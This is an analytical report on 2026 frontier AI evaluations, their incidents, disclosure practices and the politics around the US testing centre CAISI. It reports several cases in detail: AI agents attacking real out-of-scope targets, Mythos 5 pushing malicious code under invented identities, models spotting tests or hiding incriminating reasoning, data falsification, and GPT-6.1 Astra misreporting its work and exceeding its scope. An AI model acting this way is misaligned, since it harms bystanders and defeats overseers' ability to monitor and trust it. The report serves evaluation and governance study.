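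The runs also affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused. OpenAI (2026) explained that GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions came from a single run, in which it used a login token that another company's agent had left in public. Without that token, Sol might have committed fewer breaches or none.

More runs of a test narrow the range for the behaviour it covers, but provide no evidence about other kinds of behaviour. OpenAI noted this limit for Astra's zero result on the planted-target test, which covered only two planted services in unusually hard hacking problems. Six days after the launch, it expanded the card's discussion of what such results can't establish. UK AISI has the same problem because it built its Astra test from past incidents. It calls finding new kinds of failure an urgent and open question.

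### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness had already cast doubt on Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in Apollo Research's tests. It can also weaken alarming results, since a model may attack targets because it has correctly worked out that they are simulated and nobody can get hurt.

Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra for strategic deception. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of samples at one of the higher effort settings, and 51% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Given how often Astra mentioned being tested and how short the testing time was, Apollo concluded that the low rate of bad behaviour was not substantial evidence either way.

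In UK AISI's simulation, Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the 29.2% figure is much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. However, UK AISI points out that models in earlier incidents wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then attacked real targets.

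Companies can reduce the problem by using real work as test material. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step, while another model simulated the tools. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, so even this test was somewhat distinguishable from real work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. An outside evaluator would struggle to repeat this test without the company's records of real work.

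Neither kind of tester can count suspicions that a model doesn't write down. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may instead be a warning sign. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from the system card, and OpenAI may not be able to either.

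Making tests more realistic has limited benefit. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, according to UK AISI's summary of the study.

Evaluators can also change what the model knows and see whether its behaviour changes. UK AISI did this after the July incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute gave the model a summary of its actions, then either let it carry on or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions, the summary made clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

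This made no difference to how often Mythos 5 attacked, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model would agree that an attack would be harmful and then carry it out. In its reasoning, it often wrongly concluded that a real target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. UK AISI calls this motivated reasoning. This pattern makes the July attack much harder to excuse as an honest misunderstanding.

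Anthropic replayed the incident from a chosen point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Every replay began after Mythos 5 had already reached an unusual situation, so the 83% doesn't mean that it attacks in most tests. The result does suggest that the original attack was not a fluke in that situation.

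Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In the test incidents of summer 2026, someone other than the developer was often the first to notice.

Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, disclosed it publicly before OpenAI traced it to one of its own evaluations. OpenAI made its own disclosure on 21 July, according to eWEEK. As the company running the test, OpenAI should have been best placed to notice that its agents had got out.

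Another case took longer to be reported. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Help Net Security reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed later that month that the agent had accessed non-public files as well as public ones. ANI reports that Narayan cited the case in his October speech, when he promised procedures for responding to incidents with AI agents.

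Anthropic disclosed three breaches of its own on 30 July. An outside firm ran the misconfigured testing environment, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The company deserves credit for disclosing the breaches voluntarily, but outsiders still have only its word that there were three.

Contractors also found some cases. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfiguration had connected its hacking tests to the internet. Irregular had given a fictional target a name that happened to match a real website's address, and the model broke into the real site after being told it had no internet access. Irregular reported related incidents with other companies' models in the same environment, and on 6 August Meta reported another case from a misconfigured test at Irregular. Because Irregular serves several companies, one mistake in its set-up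 can affect all of them.

UK AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. It told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day. This was much faster than the Medicare disclosure, but UK AISI caught the agents through a general security alarm for unusual network traffic rather than monitoring designed for the test.

### When UK AISI's own test reached real people

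UK AISI had set out to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' classifiers switched off. Both were common practice. The agents used that internet access rather than breaking out of the sandbox that separated them from the institute's other systems.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 mistook two real software developers for part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It submitted malicious code to a public project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on people's vigilance. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the Mythos 5 case was the clearest example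 the institute had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to.

UK AISI accepted part of the blame. The instructions listed which networks were in scope but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible without going beyond the rules. This can't be the full explanation, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The institute also said it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough.

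UK AISI also had a warning. In the cheating study, published four days before these runs began, it described a model that faced another accidentally impossible task. That model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. UK AISI strengthened its systems afterwards, but its July runs again had open internet access and no live monitoring. The institute should face the same hard questions as a company that had ignored such a warning.

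Once the alarm went off, staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. UK AISI cut internal access to the most capable models and paused its high-risk tests. It worked with GitHub, which hosted the targeted project, to remove what the agent had left behind. iTnews reports that UK AISI also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour. UK AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident. That would be a useful check, but UK AISI was still agreeing the scope with METR, much as a company does with an evaluator it invites.

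The institute's new controls are meant to make it less dependent on an agent's good behaviour:

- Staff have to justify internet access for each test, and network controls limit what an agent can reach.
- Monitoring during a run can flag or block an action that is out of scope.
- Extra checks before a run confirm that the task has a solution within the rules.

After its own breaches, Anthropic introduced something similar, a classifier that blocks an agent's attempts to escape a test or use an unexpected internet connection, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic announced on 31 August that external cyber testing had resumed, and UK AISI announced on 1 October that it was resuming its high-risk tests.

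The institute also decided to run future evaluations without internet access, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. An agent that can't download tools may appear weaker than it would be when used by an attacker, and an artificial network makes the test easier to recognize.

The new controls didn't prevent another configuration error. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, in all 23 completed runs. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a set-up mistake had given the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no internet access this time, so the mistake put nobody outside at risk. But they started as if they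 had already broken in, so the perfect score doesn't show whether they could have done so by themselves.

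## What happens to the results: publication, political control and release decisions

UK AISI disclosed the set-up mistake along with the perfect score, so readers knew to discount the result. This was possible because the institute publishes some of its own findings. Other findings become public only through the company whose model was tested, and some are never published.

### From the evaluator to the public

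An evaluator normally reports its findings to the developer first, so that the developer can fix any flaws before the details become public. The developer then decides what to include in its system card, and the evaluator may publish its own account, sometimes weeks later. For most of September, OpenAI's summary of UK AISI's tests on GPT-6 Astra was the only account available.

The cards of 2026 do mention what public evaluators found, but they leave out some of the numbers.

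| Model and evaluator | What the company's card printed | What the evaluator published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, UK AISI | One complete attack on a simulated network in ten attempts | Three in ten, with no explanation of the change |
| GPT-5.5, CAISI | Better than earlier GPT models on hacking challenges, without scores | 71% on one set of challenges, in a report about DeepSeek |
| Claude Mythos Preview, probably UK AISI | The first model to complete a simulated attack on a company, without the number of attempts | Three completions in ten attempts |
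| GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI | Attacks on out-of-scope targets in 12% of samples, without a rate for older models | A completed attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

Nothing suggests the companies made anything up, and OpenAI was frank about UK AISI's jailbreaks in its card for GPT-5.6. But readers need the missing numbers to judge how serious a finding is.

CAISI's findings are even harder to trace. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, found flaws too sensitive to print, or told other parts of the government instead of the companies. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct, and each would lead to a different opinion of the centre.

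A missing report can be informative when an evaluator usually publishes. In a hypothetical example, a quarter of models have a serious flaw, and an evaluator publishes 80% of its reassuring results but only 20% of its worrying ones. A reader who knows that a model was tested but sees no report should put the chance of a serious flaw at (0.25 × 0.80) / (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20), or about 57%. If the evaluator stops publishing altogether, the estimate returns to 25%, because the report is then missing whether or not the model is flawed.

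### When and why CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the public had seen few of them. In early June it stopped publishing altogether, when officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to halt publication of its model assessments while the administration put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal story. President Trump had signed the order on 2 June, the week before the story appeared. In August, Congress began asking about the halt, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November.

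The official reason does little to explain the halt, since an agency can keep publishing while others design a new framework. The Journal's unnamed sources pointed to two motives.

One was security. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to have a bigger role in evaluating models. This was a reasonable concern after Mythos Preview, because an attacker could learn from a detailed assessment which model to use and what to use it for.

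The other was control over model evaluation. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more of it. Others in the administration were annoyed with him because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains that the order divided testing among several national security organisations, including the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, rather than giving CAISI the central role. A White House memo from the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats and left CAISI out.

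Both motives probably played a part, but security alone doesn't explain everything. In May, the White House had told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, though a list of partners is of no use to an attacker. CAISI could also have released a score or a one-line verdict without describing an attack. UK AISI kept publishing results for the same American companies' models, so the halt did little to keep their abilities secret.

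The halt was supposed to last while the administration implemented the order, but CAISI was still silent in November. By then it was also hard to find out what the order had produced, because the administration had declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In September it had reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Cairncross's office, which refused to release the documents, had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American testers had finished.

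### Two directors, ten million dollars and a line to the White House

The centre was also losing its leaders at the time. In April, the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the post, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

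Chris Fall replaced him and resigned after about three months. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the resignation to July. The head of NIST, the centre's parent body, has also been acting director since then.

Estimates of the centre's funding differ slightly. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, and ABC News puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, for a total of about $15 million, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI's budget is $80–90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

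Two former government officials told the Associated Press that in the autumn the centre's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, saw a wider pattern of officials treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy. He thought this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a longer version of the same story, also quotes Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn, who asked what role government testing would play if companies were encouraged to set up or hire their own evaluators.

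Others argue that placing the centre closer to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible. Independence had not brought CAISI much influence, since by Transformer's account it was only marginally involved in the government's two biggest decisions about models in June. A small technical office might achieve more if its findings reached the White House instead of staying in the Commerce Department.

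By November, though, the centre still had no permanent director and its budget was unchanged. The request for more money was recent, so it might still be granted. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but this is weak reassurance while the centre publishes nothing, because outsiders would have no original to compare with an altered version. The informality makes this worse, since a formal reporting line would at least leave a record of who may see a draft and who may ask for changes.

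### The bill to put the centre into law

CAISI exists by executive decision, so a later administration could close it or reassign its work. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would establish it in law. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

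Obernolte himself called the sum insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. Transformer attributes the lower sum to a procedural rule that kept the committee from going above $20 million.

The bill also orders a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed putting it in another department, such as Energy or State, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth, which may conflict with finding faults in American products. However, CAISI was able to share its work with the public and other researchers because NIST is a civilian agency. Analysts told the Journal that this sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies had more control.

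A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it might not have prevented the events of June. Neither Roll Call nor Transformer describes a clause that would require the centre to publish, and an administration can stop an office from publishing without closing it. A short clause requiring the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time, with exceptions for classified material, would address this problem more directly than a larger budget.

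The bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January have to be reintroduced. The unanimous vote suggests that this one could return.

### Why Fable 5 went offline for 18 days

SecureWorld suggests judging CAISI by whether its assessments change what companies release, rather than by how many models it has evaluated. The repairs of 2025 meet that standard because they improved the products' protections, although they didn't determine whether a product could be on the market. Some of them closed gaps that could be exploited simply by telling the model that a human had already reviewed the request.

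In June 2026 the US Commerce Department's export controls took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline three days after their release. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login. The controls lasted from 12 to 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

According to press reports collected in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, the trigger was the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found, which the company raised with senior officials on 11 June. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If these reports are right, officials got their decisive evidence from a private company even though they had their own testing centre. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

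The two sides describe the next day differently. Administration officials told the Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove it and had heard nothing about a threat to national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

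The bypass was probably not the only reason for the controls. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had used the same technique. How they reached that conclusion is unclear, and Anthropic said they never raised it with the company. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, others were angry that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 before the government could set up the clearinghouse planned under the June executive order. The order was voluntary and had been issued a week before Fable 5 came out. More than 100 security experts and technology executives asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models could find the same kinds of flaw.

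No public evidence suggests that a government test caused the suspension. The government's testing before launch found no universal jailbreak. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

Government testing had a clearer role in bringing the model back. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that CAISI's evaluation of the old and new safeguards was part of the process. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). But politics also mattered, because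 Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had pressed the department to help reopen access. It is therefore hard to say how much the test results counted.

CAISI's favourable verdict on the safeguards is public only because Anthropic reported it. CAISI had already been under orders not to publish for about three weeks, so it could not release the test behind the verdict or add a reservation. Anthropic may have described the verdict perfectly, but in the year's most important dispute over a model's safety, the public had to rely on one of the parties for the government's technical opinion.

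The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its launch of GPT-5.6 in June. OpenAI complied but said that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default". UK AISI had found serious weaknesses in the model's safeguards, but none of the reports on the decision cite them as the reason. The US government published no findings, and UK AISI, whose findings did become public, had no say over the American release.

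### The model OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. OpenAI did not identify them, according to The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*. The model did not always report its actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond its task without asking the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it described its work (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026).

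Part of the trouble arose because the new model was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is complete. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but it is also more likely to bypass one that somebody put there on purpose. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

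This is the clearest case of test results stopping a release in 2026, and the tests were the company's own. OpenAI gave up a launch a day before its annual developer conference, which a company is unlikely to do just for show. The sacrifice was limited, however, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and UK AISI was testing a GPT-6.2 Astra by December. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure after the summer's incidents, and days earlier it had paused much of its work on its most capable models. The decision shows that internal tests can stop a release, but not that they would have stopped this one without that pressure. OpenAI hasn't published the scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

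The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is unfavourable to public testing. OpenAI published UK AISI's finding about that model's out-of-scope attacks in its card and still released the model. It cancelled the next model's launch after its own tests found a similar fault. The second fault may have been more serious, and OpenAI had a reason to discount UK AISI's result because its internal tests had suggested the opposite. In both cases, the company's decision followed its internal tests.

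| Decision | What prompted it | Part played by a public evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Two flaws in the released product | CAISI found them |
| Anthropic restructured its safeguards, 2025 | A new class of attack | Government testers found it |
| The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon's report of a bypass | CAISI had tested the model, with little apparent influence |
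| The department lifted the restrictions, June 2026 | A new classifier and negotiations | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards |
| OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | A government request | CAISI had a peripheral role |
| OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's own judgement | UK AISI's unfavourable finding appeared in the card |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's internal tests | None reported |

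Government-funded tests have led to better safeguards, but there is no confirmed case of one stopping or delaying a launch. Unconfirmed cases may exist, because a company that receives bad results from UK AISI three weeks before a launch can postpone it, and neither side has to disclose why. The institute would then have had the influence it wants without any public evidence of it.

### Commercial interest and political dependence

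A company's commercial interest predictably biases it towards results that make its model look safe. GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that companies can overcome this bias, because customers would have noticed the faults that stopped its release. Customers don't want to pay for an agent that ignores instructions and then misreports what it did. A company has much less commercial reason to hold a model back when the likely victims are other people, as with a model that follows instructions perfectly and could help its user make a weapon. No company is known to have shelved a finished model because of that kind of risk in 2026, although several have released such models with stronger safeguards.

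Public evaluators need the companies' goodwill, which can affect a result even if no one gives an order. Staff may soften a report's wording or accept a short deadline without complaint because they will need access to the next model in a few weeks.

The dependence may grow as companies give more help. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, technical staff to work beside government testers and a large amount of computing power for government testing and research. It also offered to contribute evaluations that the government could use across the industry. This would greatly help a centre with $10 million a year, but the centre would be testing Anthropic's models partly on computing power that Anthropic provided, and might be using Anthropic's evaluations to test its competitors. Money from Congress would be safer because Anthropic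 could not withdraw it.

Companies also lobby for their evaluators. In June, OpenAI asked the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities, and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer praised the centre's testing. OpenAI may have found CAISI competent, which would be consistent with the flaws the centre found in ChatGPT Agent. It may also have preferred an advisory civilian centre over security agencies that might delay a launch. Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that taking part in voluntary testing makes companies look responsible and increases demand for security products.

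Evaluators may also find it hard to be severe with former colleagues, and younger staff may hope for a job at a company they are testing. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, for example, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. But people who know how to test frontier models have often learned it by working on them, and an evaluator that excluded them would miss more flaws. Disclosure and rules about financial interests are a better answer. Burns had gone further than most such rules require by giving up his equity, but the White House removed him anyway. That was a poor way to guard against capture, because it penalised him for a past employer after he had given up his financial tie to it, and it came during a political quarrel with that employer.

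Ministers can press an evaluator for gentle findings about companies they regard as national champions, or for harsh ones about a company they dislike. President Trump called Anthropic a "radical-left, woke company", but after the Fable 5 negotiations he praised its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for responding "very responsibly". If CAISI had published a damning report on Anthropic in the spring or a glowing one in July, many readers would have suspected political influence, even if the report was right.

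UK AISI is close to power too. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer says such links give the institute more influence across government than CAISI has. They also make it more awkward for the institute to publish something that embarrasses ministers. Its record of openness so far is fairly good. In July it published a detailed account of its own failure, and in September it acknowledged that it had not had access to Mythos 5.1.

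Readers can allow for a company's bias because they know which way it runs. A company's favourable claims deserve less weight than its unfavourable ones, which makes Anthropic's admission that Opus 5.5 refused fewer malicious requests than any other model it evaluated more believable. Readers can't correct for the bias of an evaluator under political control in the same way, because they may not know what the politicians wanted at the time. They would have to check the work itself, using the methods, the number of runs and the scores. CAISI gave them much of this information for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, a month before the White House told it to stop.
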